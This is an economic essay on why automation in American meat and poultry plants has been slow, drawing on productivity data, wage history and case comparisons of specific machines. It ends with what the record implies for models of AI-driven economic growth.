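American meat and poultry plants employed 399,000 people in 1987 and 562,000 in 2025, according to *Employment for Manufacturing*, a table in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's online database. Employment rose 41 per cent over the decades in which the industry bought its gutting lines and leg-boning machines, despite a fall from 526,000 in 2001 to 482,000 in 2014.

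### Output per hour since 1987

More workers could still be consistent with successful automation if each produced much more than before. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics measures output per hour by taking the industry's sales to outside customers, adjusting them for price changes and dividing by hours worked. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) shows that output per hour rose by 0.3 per cent a year from 1987 to 2025, or about 12 per cent in total. At that rate it would take about 230 years to double.

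The table uses the employment figures and FRED's *Hours Worked for Manufacturing*, *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing* and, for all American factories, *Manufacturing Sector*. Both output columns are indexes in which 2017 equals 100.

| Year | Workers in meat and poultry | Hours worked | Output per hour, meat and poultry | Output per hour, all manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 399,000 | 775 million | 87 | 46 |
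| 2001 | 526,000 | 1,038 million | 92 | 71 |
| 2009 | 500,000 | 952 million | 112 | 96 |
| 2019 | 535,000 | 1,116 million | 100 | 98 |
| 2024 | 561,000 | 1,131 million | 100 | 96 |

Output per hour in manufacturing more than doubled over the same period, but an unusual share of that growth came from computer makers, whose output per hour grew by 13 per cent a year. In food manufacturing as a whole it grew by 0.4 per cent a year, so meat plants were close to the average for food factories. Between 2009 and 2024, output per hour did not grow in manufacturing as a whole, and it fell in meat plants. It fell by another 2.5 per cent in meat plants in 2025, by which time the industry had lost more than half of what it gained between 1987 and 2009. In manufacturing, output per hour was about 2 per cent higher in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to FRED's separate quarterly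 series.

Decades of automation barely show in the official figures, partly because automating one job, even very successfully, saves only a small share of an industry's labour. Gutting by hand all the chickens slaughtered in 2024 would take about 118 million hours of work at 1968 rates, compared with about 22 million on modern lines. The difference is 8 or 9 per cent of all the hours the industry works, and plants made some of that saving before 1987, when the official series begins.

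Some of the gain went to shoppers. USDA reports that the inflation-adjusted retail price of whole chickens fell from $1.38 to $0.62 between 1960 and 1997. It credits specialised processing equipment and closer links between breeding and slaughter. Cheaper feed and faster-growing birds surely mattered more than gutting machines. Americans responded by eating nearly twice as much chicken per person in the early 1990s as in the early 1970s, and plants needed more people to cut it up.

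### What boneless meat does to the measure

A plant that starts boning its chickens needs many more hours of labour per bird, but the price of the bird rises much less, because most of the price is the cost of the live animal. Sales per hour of labour therefore fall even if every job in the plant has become faster.

Suppose a whole chicken sells for $5 and a deboned one for $7, and prices never change. Over some years, new machines cut the labour needed for each product by a quarter, and customers switch from mostly whole birds to mostly boneless meat.

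| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per whole bird | 2 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Labour per boned bird | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Share of birds sold boned | 20% | 80% |
| Sales per hour of labour | $135 | $147 |

In an invented example, a plant's output per hour rises by a third for each product but by only 9 per cent overall, because the plant shifts toward products with lower output per hour. Nobody has published a version of the official series that holds the mix of products fixed, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

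The shift to cutting up carcasses at the plant is well documented, at least for red meat. In *Consolidation in U.S. Meatpacking*, a USDA study of confidential census records, MacDonald, Ollinger and colleagues (2000) found that beef cut up at the plant rose from 9 per cent of the value of cattle plants' shipments in 1963 to 56 per cent in 1992. They warned that comparing plants by pounds of meat alone is misleading, because a plant that also cuts up carcasses has more workers and equipment for the same weight.

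The cutting had previously been done outside the plant, mostly by butchers in shops and wholesalers' warehouses. When it moved into the plant, the hours spent on it moved too, and whatever the food business saved overall appeared partly in the figures for retailing.

The Bureau did not yet have full census figures for 2024 and 2025, so it estimated output from past relationships with other data. Beef plants have also been short of cattle in recent years, and a plant running well below capacity still needs most of its crew. Neither problem explains why output per hour was already 11 per cent below its 2009 peak in 2019, before the pandemic and the cattle shortage.

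### Iowa Beef Packers and the single cut

The biggest change in how Americans cut beef since the 1960s involved little new machinery. Iowa Beef Packers, later called IBP, opened its first plant in Denison, Iowa, in 1961. Older packers worked in multi-storey buildings in cities such as Chicago and shipped whole sides of beef to shops, where skilled butchers cut them up. IBP built single-storey plants near the cattle, and from 1967 it also cut up the sides there and shipped the pieces in boxes.

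IBP, which Tyson bought in 2001, moved sides of beef past a row of workers, each of whom made the same cut on every side. A newcomer could learn one cut in weeks, whereas a butcher has to know every cut on the animal. Large American plants now normally use the same kind of line.

Splitting the work this way let plants keep running with a turnover they could not have sustained if every worker had been a fully trained butcher. MacDonald and colleagues reported that in some plants as many workers left in a year as the plant employed. Suppose a new worker takes four weeks to learn a cut and works at half speed during that time. If each job is refilled once a year, the plant loses two weeks' work per job, about 4 per cent of the wage bill, plus any meat the learners waste.

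Recent turnover figures are scarce, but plants continued to have trouble keeping workers. In 2019, before the pandemic, The National Provisioner reported that plants were changing their policies to retain people and fill shifts.

Larger plants spread with the new system and had lower costs. MacDonald and Ollinger (2005), in *Technology, Labor Wars, and Producer Dynamics*, estimated that the move to larger beef plants had cut the industry's processing costs by 35 per cent by 2002, compared with what they would otherwise have been. Processing costs exclude cattle, which account for most of a beef plant's spending. Few of the machines described so far have matched that reduction.

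### How pay fell

Until the early 1980s, red-meat workers were well paid and many belonged to unions. MacDonald and colleagues put union membership in the meat industry, including poultry, at 46 per cent in 1980. The main union's base wage was $10.69 an hour in 1982, when companies began pressing for $8.25, the rate at plants without a union. Between 1983 and 1986, 158 work stoppages at cattle and hog plants involved 40,000 workers. Some companies closed plants and reopened them without a union. Wilson, an old Chicago packer, went bankrupt in 1983 and cut the wage at one pork plant from $10.69 to $6.50, according to Bunk's history of the business, *The Industry that Stayed*. By 1987 union membership had fallen to 21 per cent.

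The table converts MacDonald and colleagues' average hourly wages into 1992 dollars, using the inflation rates they give.

| | 1972 | 1982 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-meat plants, average | $15.10 | $13.10 | $8.60 |
| Red-meat plants with 1,000 or more workers | $17.90 | $14.50 | $8.70 |
| Poultry plants, average | $8.00 | $7.30 | $7.40 |

Red-meat workers lost about a third of their real wage in the ten years after 1982, while poultry workers, who had earned little more than half as much, lost almost nothing. The consumer price index may overstate inflation, and MacDonald and colleagues calculated that correcting for this would reduce the 20-year fall in real wages at the largest plants from more than 50 per cent to 40. *The Decline of Meatpacking Wages* (2014), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, put the fall in meatpackers' real pay since 1979 at 28 per cent, against 1.5 per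 cent for industrial workers generally.

Since 1987 hourly pay and benefits in meat and poultry plants have risen by 2.9 per cent a year, about as fast as consumer prices. The average wage in 2022–24 was $23.88 an hour, compared with $34.30 across the economy, according to *The H-2B visa program has ballooned without being fixed* (2025) by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions. Immigrants' share of the workforce rose from 22 per cent in 1994 to 46 per cent in 2024. They earned $20.69 an hour on average, compared with $26.20 for workers born in the United States. The institute argues that employers deliberately recruited immigrants to avoid unions. But union membership had already halved by 1987, so the later rise in immigration cannot have caused most of the fall in pay.

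Lower pay reduces the value of a machine that replaces workers. At the 20 per cent yearly charge that Tyson's target return implies, a machine that replaces five workers who each cost $79,000 a year is worth buying for up to about $2 million, if it wastes no meat and costs nothing to run. If those workers cost a third less, the limit drops to about $1.3 million. An equipment maker that needed $1.5 million a machine to cover its development costs would have customers only at the higher labour cost.

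Splitting the work could also have made it easier to automate, because repeating one cut is closer to what a machine can do than a butcher's whole job is. Engineers did start with single cuts, such as the shoulder cut on chickens and the four scribing cuts on beef. But even a single cut requires a feel for where the bone is, which low-wage workers also have.

### Raids and a pandemic

If cheap labour delays automation, a sudden loss of workers should speed it up. Immigration agents created a rough test of this in December 2006, when they raided six Swift & Company plants and arrested about 1,300 people. Swift hired replacements, and the plants returned to normal output within months. That was too little time to order and install a boning line, let alone develop one. The arrests also removed only 0.25 per cent of the industry's workers, too few to affect the national figures. Hours worked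 across the industry rose by 3 per cent the following year. The raids are better evidence of how quickly a plant can replace workers than of whether it would buy machines if it could not.

The pandemic affected far more plants. Pork production fell below 40 per cent of plants' capacity in April 2020 as workers fell ill and plants closed. But the crisis was brief, and an outbreak that may end in two months gives a firm little reason to buy a machine that takes eight years to pay for itself. Over 2020 as a whole, hours worked in the industry rose slightly and output per hour fell by about 1 per cent.

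The hiring difficulties that followed lasted longer and led companies to plan for more automation, including Tyson's $1.3 billion programme. Output per hour rose by 8 per cent in 2022 but had lost the whole gain by 2024. Changes in meat prices or staffing are likelier explanations than automation, because plants do not normally remove enough machines in two years to reverse such a gain.

From 2019 to 2025 hourly pay and benefits rose by 5.8 per cent a year, about two points faster than consumer prices, as one would expect if workers were hard to find. Even so, output per hour fell by 0.3 per cent a year over the same period. Higher pay may still lead plants to install more machines, since many of the orders for them would be recent.

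In 2025 the federal government stepped up deportations and cancelled many immigrants' work permits. In June agents arrested more than 70 workers at Glenn Valley Foods, a meat processor in Omaha. About 30 per cent of the industry's workers are not citizens, although many are permanent residents or have another legal right to work. Employment in the industry nevertheless rose by about 1,000 over the year, and hours fell by 0.7 per cent, less than output did. These national figures could easily hide severe shortages in particular towns.

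Employers are lobbying to use the H-2B visa, a permit for temporary jobs outside farming, for year-round work in meat plants, according to the Economic Policy Institute. In 2024 the government approved only 311 H-2B jobs for butchers and slaughterers, at an average wage of $16.66 an hour. If Congress allowed year-round use, the labor shortage might end without more machines.

The institute would rather give immigrant workers permanent residence, which it estimates would raise their wages by about 20 per cent and encourage investment. It calculates that this would add only 3.75 per cent to the industry's payroll, which is too little to change many decisions about buying machines. The payroll of a boning line staffed mainly by immigrants would rise much more.

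### Evidence from factories and farms

Economists have better designs for studying scarce labour in other industries. Immigrants tend to settle where earlier immigrants from the same country live, so some American cities received many more low-skilled workers than others in the 1980s and 1990s for reasons that had little to do with local factories. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis 2011) used this difference to compare plants making equipment and metal products. Plants in cities where low-skilled labour grew faster adopted significantly less machinery per unit of output, although they had started with similar plans. An earlier version, *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique*, used surveys from 1988 and 1993 and found that comparable plants used less automation where low-skilled workers were plentiful, even within narrow industries.

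Lewis's study is the strongest evidence that cheap labour slows the spread of machines. But the factories it covers were choosing whether to buy working machines that were already on sale. A chicken company deciding whether to buy a leg-boning machine faces the same choice, but a beef company that wants a robot to bone a whole side does not, because nobody sells one. Meat companies also recruit workers from far away and bring them to small towns, so a town's labour supply depends partly on the local plant's demand for workers.

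*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) studied the opposite change, a sudden loss of workers. Under the bracero programme, nearly half a million Mexicans a year did seasonal work on American farms. The government ended it in December 1964, hoping to raise wages for American farm workers. Clemens and colleagues found archive records of how many braceros had worked in each state, then compared changes in wages and employment in states that had relied on them heavily, such as California and Texas, with changes in states that had not.

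Their model shows why the effect on wages depends on machines. In a typical state where braceros had been 30 per cent of the workforce:

- if farmers change nothing, wages rise by about 12 per cent
- if farmers can buy more of their existing equipment, wages rise by about 3 per cent
- if farmers already use both an old method and one that needs less labour, and can switch between them, wages do not rise at all

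In the last case, each farm that moves to the less labour-intensive method frees workers for the others, until the shortage ends. The data did not fit the 12 per cent prediction, and Clemens and colleagues detected no effect on wages or employment. They point to new machinery and changes in crops as the likely reasons. Tomato growers in California, for example, could already buy a mechanical harvester, and nearly all who grew for canneries switched to it within a few years.

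For a crop with no such machine, the model predicts that wages rise and output falls until some farmers switch to another crop. The same could happen in meat plants, where a company that cannot find workers to debone chicken can sell more bone-in chicken, such as drumsticks and whole birds.

Between 2019 and 2025 the meat industry looked more like a crop that has not been mechanized. Pay rose faster than prices, output fell by 0.2 per cent a year, and output per hour did not improve. The comparison is loose because pay in all food manufacturing rose by 4.7 per cent a year, so much of the increase was not specific to meat, and the cattle shortage accounts for some of the lost output.

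### Cheap labour or poor machines

Plants may still bone meat by hand because labour is cheap, in which case higher wages would lead them to install machines. Or the machines may not be good enough, in which case higher wages would mostly make meat more expensive.

Wages alone cannot explain which jobs plants automated. In 1982, poultry workers earned $5.06 an hour and red-meat workers earned $9.06, yet chicken plants automated much more than beef plants. The first gutting machines went on sale when American poultry wages were around $2.40 an hour. The same companies paid similar wages to workers who gutted birds and workers who boned them, but mainly replaced the ones who gutted with machines. Differences in the work and in the animals must explain most of this variation in automation.

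When a machine almost works, though, wages can decide whether a plant buys it. Boning chicken breasts is the clearest example. By Subbiah's figures, machines leave 3 to 4 percentage points more meat on the bone than people do, just under the earlier break-even loss of 4.3 per cent. If labour cost a quarter more, the break-even loss would rise above 5 per cent and the machine would be easier to justify. If labour cost a third less, it would fall below 3 per cent and the plant would keep boning by hand. Europe's switch to breast-boning machines does not clearly distinguish between the two explanations, because labour was short there but the birds were also smaller and the cut simpler.

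Beef is different because the Australian programme to bone a whole side did not produce a machine to sell. If the wage of American beef boners doubled, plants would still have no machine to buy, although the higher wage might persuade an equipment maker to spend ten years trying to build one.

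## What set the pace in each case

Wages affect whether a plant buys a machine that almost works, but they do not explain why some machines worked decades before others. The table compares nine attempts to automate work in meat plants. The last column is a judgement.

| Technology | Working prototype | First sale | Present use | What it must sense | Cost of an error | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
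| Gutting chickens | Unknown | 1970s | Nearly all chickens in large US plants | Nothing, because the shackle positions the bird | A torn gut to clean up, or a gram or two of meat | Uneven birds |
| Fixed machines for chicken breasts | Unknown | About the early 1990s | Almost all of Europe, a minority of US plants (2018) | Size of the bird | Meat left on the frame, bone in the fillet | Lower yield than a good crew |
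| Robot for the chicken shoulder cut | By 2012 | None | Plant trial in 2020 | Position of the joint, force on the knife | Meat left on the frame, bone in the fillet | Hidden bones |
| Hanging live chickens | By 2003 | None known | People do the job | Which way the bird faces, and whether it is sitting | A bruised or badly hung bird | Few workers saved |
| Grading beef by camera | By 1983 | Unknown; official use from 2009 | About 60% of US beef grading (2023) | Fat and muscle on a cut surface | A wrong grade on undamaged meat | Agreement on the standard |
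| X-ray lamb cutter | Unknown | By 2011 | Some large plants in Australia and New Zealand; share unknown | Position of each rib | A cut through a rib | Cost for smaller plants |
| Scribing beef sides | Unknown | In production from 2023 | At least two Australian plants, one on trial | Cutting points on the side | A cut off its line | Variation in carcass size |
| Boning a whole beef side | None complete | None | None | Most of the bones, and where they meet the meat | Lost meat from expensive cuts | Variety of carcasses and cuts |
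| Packing raw meat in trays | By 2019, in a laboratory | 2026 | Unknown | Position and angle of each piece | A second try, or a dropped piece | Soft pieces lying at any angle |

People usually blame slow automation in meat plants on difficult tasks, line-speed rules, small or varied production, or wet, soft meat that is hard to handle. Comparing pairs of cases tests each explanation only roughly, because no two cases differ in just one way.

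### Gutting and deboning

A chicken company guts and bones its birds in the same building, with the same managers and inspectors and similar wages for both crews. Gutting machines came into common use two to three decades after they went on sale. Breast-boning machines have been on sale for about as long, but most American plants still bone breasts with knives. Low wages and cautious managers cannot explain the difference, because both apply equally to the gutting line.

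The tasks differ in difficulty and in how much a mistake costs. The National Provisioner gave the example of a plant that processes a million birds a week and recovers 5 more grams of breast meat from each. At 2014 retail prices, that meat is worth $990,000 a year, or the pay of about 12 workers at the $79,000 assumed earlier. A plant earns less than the retail price, but the sum is still large for an error of about the weight of a sheet of paper per bird. A gutting machine can be off by 5 grams and lose the plant far less.

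Gutting machines also save more labour than breast machines. If a line running at 140 birds a minute once needed 105 workers and now needs 20, the machines save about 0.6 workers for each bird per minute. Meyn's figures for its breast machine, 33 workers saved at 117 birds a minute, work out to less than 0.3. Even if both machines had worked equally well, plants would have had more reason to buy the gutting machine, because it saves about twice as much labour at the same line speed.

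Legs and breasts make a closer comparison, since both jobs involve taking meat off bone. Joe Swanson of the Iowa processor West Liberty Foods said that the company used machines to cut up the back half of the bird and bone the thighs, but that machines were still closing the gap with hand boning on the front half (Fuhrman 2018, *Tight labor market pushes processors toward automation of trimming and deboning operations*). This fits the idea that the difficulty of the cut matters, because the front half contains the awkward shoulder joint. But Meyn's whole-leg machine saves 24 workers while processing the legs of only 35 birds a minute, according to WATT PoultryUSA. That is about 0.7 workers for each bird per minute, more than twice the saving on breasts. Plants may have bought leg machines first because the cut was easier, because the saving was larger, or both.

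### American and European poultry plants

Line-speed limits apply to gutting, which both American and European plants do by machine. According to Pugliese, a German plant raised its speed from 225 to 250 birds a minute when demand grew. The general American limit makes similar machines less productive, but plants there still use them.

Europe and the United States differ mainly in boning, which Europe does by machine and the United States mostly by hand. Pugliese found it unclear whether line-speed rules affected the automation of boning. *Rise of robotics in the meat processing industry* (Pellegrini, 2017) attributes Europe's faster lines to robotic automation. The law is a simpler explanation, since the American speed in that comparison, about 140 birds a minute, is the legal limit.

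European plants also had fewer workers available to hire, smaller birds and an easier cut, so comparing the two continents cannot show how much any one of these differences matters.

Comparing plants within the United States is a better test, because some have waivers to run at up to 175 birds a minute. If the speed limit were holding back boning machines, these plants should have more of them. But the fast plants that Harris-Adamson and colleagues visited had matched their staffing to their line speeds. The researchers were studying injuries and did not count machines, so they could have missed a modest difference. Still, their results give no evidence that a higher speed limit leads plants to automate boning.

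### Lamb and beef

Scott Technology built both the lamb cutter and the Australian beef-boning system, with support from the same industry body. The lamb cutter sold and the beef system never reached the market, although beef offered a much larger reward per carcass.

A machine's developer also has to spread its costs over enough customers. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* estimates how much this matters for computer vision, software that interprets images. If firms developed their own systems, it would be worth automating only tasks that account for 23 per cent of the pay workers earn for visual work. If suppliers sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices, the share could rise to 88 per cent. The estimate covers visual tasks across the American economy, not cutting robots, and AI has become much cheaper since. The Australian beef programme was close to the case of a firm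 developing its own system, because it designed its system around one plant whose layout others did not share.

The lamb cutter divides a carcass into three with straight cuts, while the beef system was supposed to make 12 main cuts, some of them around curved bones. When Intelligent Robotics tried only four straight cuts on a side of beef, its robot worked. That robot went into production about 12 years after several New Zealand plants were running lamb cutters, so for straight cuts beef was perhaps a decade behind lamb. The number and shape of the cuts probably did more to stop the 12-cut project than the size of the animal did.

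Beef has lagged in the United States too. Pellegrini reported in *Automation in meatpacking plants* (2016) that machines were catching up with workers mainly in meats other than beef.

### Grading and cutting

Cameras that grade meat took 26 years to get from a promising prototype in 1983 to official use, even though they only look at the meat and engineers found grading easier than cutting. This suggests that touching meat was not the main difficulty, because if it were, the cameras should have spread much sooner than the cutting machines.

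A plant that buys a lamb-cutting machine can weigh the meat and decide for itself whether it is worth keeping the machine, but beef buyers and sellers all have to accept a camera's grades. That need for agreement, the years spent on ultrasound and the small saving on graders make it hard to tell whether the camera gained any advantage from not touching the meat.

Cutting robots provide better evidence on how much contact matters. When Aly and colleagues reviewed them, the robots on sale were guided by images, and those guided by force were still experimental. Contact therefore seems to matter most when the blade has to follow a bone through meat that moves.

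### Tractors and telephone exchanges

Farm tractors and automatic telephone exchanges also took decades to replace older methods, and both are much better documented than meat machines. The table's figures come from *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the American tractor, and *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a study of the telephone company AT&T. The Bell System was AT&T's network of local companies.

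| Year | American farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power | Bell System converted to dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | 11% | Just begun |
| 1930 | 14% | 40% | 32% |
| 1940 | 23% | 65% | 60% |
| 1950 | 47% | 88% | Unknown |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 97% | Unknown |

Tractors seem to have spread much more slowly when measured by the number of farms that had them than by the amount of power they supplied, because large farms bought them first. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with tractors still had horses or mules, much as some chicken plants now run hand-boning lines beside their boning machines.

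Early tractors were a poor substitute for horses. They could plough, but none could work between rows of growing crops until a suitable model appeared in 1924. Rubber tyres, which made tractors more useful for hauling, arrived in 1932, and within six years 95 per cent of new American tractors had them.

Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) argue in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. In their model, farmers can rent any mix of horses, tractors, land and labour each year and always choose the most profitable. Using actual prices, farm wages and improvements in tractors, the model closely reproduces the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. Wages mattered because farming with horses took more labour than farming with tractors. Wages fell by half between 1930 and 1934, then doubled in the 1940s, when farmers bought tractors much faster.

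The same reasoning could apply to American boning rooms. Machines improved gradually while wages stayed low, so a manager who kept a hand crew may have made the right choice. The model explains why farmers waited for a better tractor, but it takes the improvement of tractors as given, so it doesn't explain why engineers needed so long to build one.

AT&T was slow both to start using automatic switches and to finish replacing manual ones. An undertaker in Kansas City invented an automatic switch in 1889, but the company opened its first dial exchange only in 1919 and closed its last manual one in 1978. The country's last hand-operated switchboard, near Fresno, California, stayed in use until 1991, according to *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (Rinehart, 2024). AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had tested automatic switches since the early 1900s,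 so a shortage of money or information cannot explain the delay.

Feigenbaum and Gross trace much of the early delay to AT&T having built its business around operators. Operators connected calls, timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Dialling required new telephones, directories and billing arrangements. Callers in large cities asked for exchanges by name, and they could not dial those names until AT&T put letters beside the digits.

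Feigenbaum and Gross represent this with a simple model. Each activity in the firm combines its own task with one shared task, such as connecting calls. Automating each of the two tasks saves half of α, and having both done by the same method, whether by people or by machines, saves β:

cost of an activity = 1 − (α ÷ 2 × number of automated tasks) − (β if both tasks use the same method)

If α is 0.2 and β is 0.15, the activity costs 0.85 when people do both tasks and 0.65 when machines do both. Automating only the shared task raises the cost from 0.85 to 0.90. When β is more than half of α, automating the shared task alone loses money even if the machine is free.

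Meat plants have milder versions of this problem. The lamb cutter missed the right rib until the plant changed how it removed hides. Swanson told Fuhrman that West Liberty's difficulties included fitting automated equipment into an existing building and disrupting the slaughter schedule. But a plant can replace one boning line and leave the next one alone, and its customers do not have to change anything. Jobs in a meat plant depend on each other less than they did at AT&T, so the problem probably delays a given plant by months or years, not decades.

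Small exchanges got dial service last. By 1940 AT&T and other companies had at least partly converted 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the study, but only 7 per cent of those outside the largest 500. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so an exchange with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion. Savings in a meat plant grow roughly in line with the number of animals, so large plants have a smaller advantage than large exchanges had. American chicken production is also so concentrated that slow adoption by small plants hardly affects the total.

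### Whether meat plants are unusually slow

Economists often measure diffusion by the time a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual users. Manuelli and Seshadri cite a study of 265 innovations in which most took 15 to 30 years. Hybrid corn took between 4 and 12 years, depending on the estimate, and steam locomotives took 54. Tractors took about 30 years, measured by pulling power.

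Gutting machines took two to three decades to go from first sale to common use. That period is slightly longer than the one the 10-to-90 measure covers, so they were not slow by this standard. Breast-boning machines seem to have replaced hand boning in Europe at a similar pace. They have spread slowly in the United States, where most plants were still boning by hand about three decades after the machines went on sale.

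Some meat technologies have also spent a long time in development. Camera grading took 29 years to go from the first prototype contract to official use, almost as long as the 30 years between the invention of the automatic telephone switch and AT&T's first dial exchange. Georgia Tech researchers published work on deboning in 1999, but plants still cannot buy their robot.

Meat plants are therefore not unusually slow to adopt machines that work well. They look slower if we count machines that never went on sale, but the usual benchmarks exclude such failures, because only a technology that eventually spread can have a 10-to-90 lag. Other industries would probably look slower too if economists counted their abandoned prototypes.

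### How far to trust the cases

Nine cases are too few to separate the causes, especially since they tend to occur together. Jobs that require little sensing, such as gutting, are often also jobs where mistakes do little damage. A machine that was easy to build but did a lot of damage when it erred, or one that was hard to build but did little, would help separate the two causes. Hanging live birds comes closest, since it is hard to automate and mistakes usually do little damage, but automating it would also save few workers.

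Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the machines. Stork's histories disagree by about five years on when it launched its first gutting machine. Meyn says in *Food Engineering* that it was the first to launch a particular kind of gutting unit in the same decade. Marel's *Groundbreaking NuTech evisceration* says that every supplier now sells a version of the system Marel introduced in 1993, but not how many plants have bought one.

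All four manufacturers that WATT PoultryUSA surveyed admitted that their boning machines could not match a very good crew. The admission is more believable because it could hurt their sales, and accounts of plants that went back to knives support it.

Repeated claims can also look like independent ones. According to WATTAgNet's *The rise of the deboning machine in US processing*, nearly complete automation of deboning is standard in Europe. But the article is an editorial announcing the WATT PoultryUSA survey, in which a Marel salesman gave almost the same figure, so the two claims are probably one estimate from someone who sells the machines.

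Researchers have also been optimistic. In The National Provisioner's *Cutting and deboning computerized butchers*, Hu said that Georgia Tech's robot was already matching people's yields, although it cut 10 birds a minute and people cut 45. Matching people was still a goal of the project that began in 2023. According to another article in The National Provisioner, the group planned to have its system working in plants soon.

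People can mostly study only the failures that somebody had a reason to describe, and the missing ones make automation look easier than it was. Meat & Livestock Australia publishes reports on the projects it funds, so there is a detailed account of what went wrong in the beef-boning programme. A manufacturer that abandons a prototype in its own workshop has no reason to announce it. This may be why the table has dates for several prototypes from universities and public programmes but none for the early gutting or breast-boning machines.

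Successful installations can also go unreported. Smithfield had been installing rib pullers for several years before the Wall Street Journal wrote about them, and a trade magazine has little reason to cover a plant that buys a machine many others already have. Current use could therefore be higher than the table suggests, particularly for American breast-boning machines, for which the only estimate is from 2018.

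Feigenbaum and Gross had a much better source because telephone companies had to tell customers when to start dialling, and local newspapers reported the date. They searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages and used company records to date the first conversion in 688 cities. Meat companies do not have to tell anyone when they replace a boning line. There appears to be no public list of which plants installed which machines, and when they removed them. Such a list would let economists compare plants with and without line-speed waivers, or plants in towns where wages rose at different rates.

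## What the record implies for forecasts of AI-driven growth

Automating all the work in meat and poultry plants, even at no cost, would by itself barely affect national growth. At the $79,000 a worker assumed earlier, the plants' 562,000 workers cost about $44 billion a year, roughly 0.15 per cent of American output. The record matters to forecasters only if boning resembles a large amount of other physical work and such work can hold back the rest of the economy.

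### How weak links limit output

Weak links are tasks that limit total output because others cannot easily stand in for them. A plant with a very fast gutting line sells no more boneless breasts if its boning crew is already working flat out. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole American economy. A simple version of their model divides all work into tasks that machines take over and tasks that stay as they were:

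Y = [s × A^ρ + (1 − s)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is total output, which starts at 1. The share of spending on the automated tasks is s, and A is the machines' productivity at those tasks, which also starts at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for too little of another. If σ is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can raise output without limit.

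Jones and Tonetti argue that σ is well below 1. In that case ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as the machines improve, and output approaches a ceiling:

largest Y = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Suppose s and σ are both 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ A + 0.5). Machines that are ten times as productive raise output from 1 to 1.82, machines a hundred times as productive raise it to 1.98, and no increase in machine productivity can raise it above 2.

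That result assumes that the other tasks keep the workers and equipment they started with. If the automated half of the economy no longer needs workers or equipment, all of its resources can move to the other half, doubling what that half has to work with. Output then doubles again, to four times its starting level. In general, the exponent in the formula for the ceiling rises from σ ÷ (1 − σ) to 1 ÷ (1 − σ). A similar shift happened in meat plants when gutting lines came to need fewer people and boning lines took on more.

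The value of σ sets a ceiling on how far automation can raise output, but growth could still be very fast for a period if automation spread quickly. If automation quadrupled output over ten years, it would add about 15 percentage points a year to growth. Over 30 years, the same increase would add less than 5 points a year.

It is also hard to say what counts as a weak link. Boning limits the supply of boneless chicken, but shoppers can buy drumsticks or eat something else. The more such alternatives people accept, the higher σ is for the economy as a whole.

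### What Jones and Tonetti found

Jones and Tonetti first used a fuller version of the model to ask how much past growth came from automation. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from moving more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but kept improving their machines, total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) would have grown 87 per cent less between 1950 and 2023.

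Gutting now employs so few people that an even faster gutting machine saves very little labour. A plant can gain much more by automating a job that people still do.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at certain tasks and nothing else changed. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, accounts for perhaps a third, if half of all pay goes to it. The table applies their formula to both shares and to the example above.

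| Tasks that AI does perfectly | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work (a third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of the economy | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 and round the gain from all cognitive work to 18 per cent. Their January 2026 slides, *Past Automation and Future AI*, used 0.5, which gives 50 per cent. Studies of how easily businesses swap machines for workers mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than those estimates because the estimates include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines. They also note that computers' share of American income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent since around 2000, although computing power has grown enormously. If σ is below 1, one would expect that share to fall as computing becomes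 cheap and plentiful.

In the projections, automation also speeds up research, so better machines lead to more ideas and more ideas lead to better machines. If machines keep improving at the pace they have across American business, growth rises only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

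Meat plants are far from the faster case. Their output per hour has grown by 0.3 per cent a year since 1987, although this understates the gain because the mix of products they sell has changed. Jones and Tonetti themselves call the faster case a break with the past.

In the slower case, whether machines ever take over the last few tasks makes almost no difference to growth for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if they do, and falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work if they don't. A forecaster who accepts this does not need to know whether a robot will ever bone a whole side of beef, because the speed at which ordinary tasks move to machines matters much more this century.

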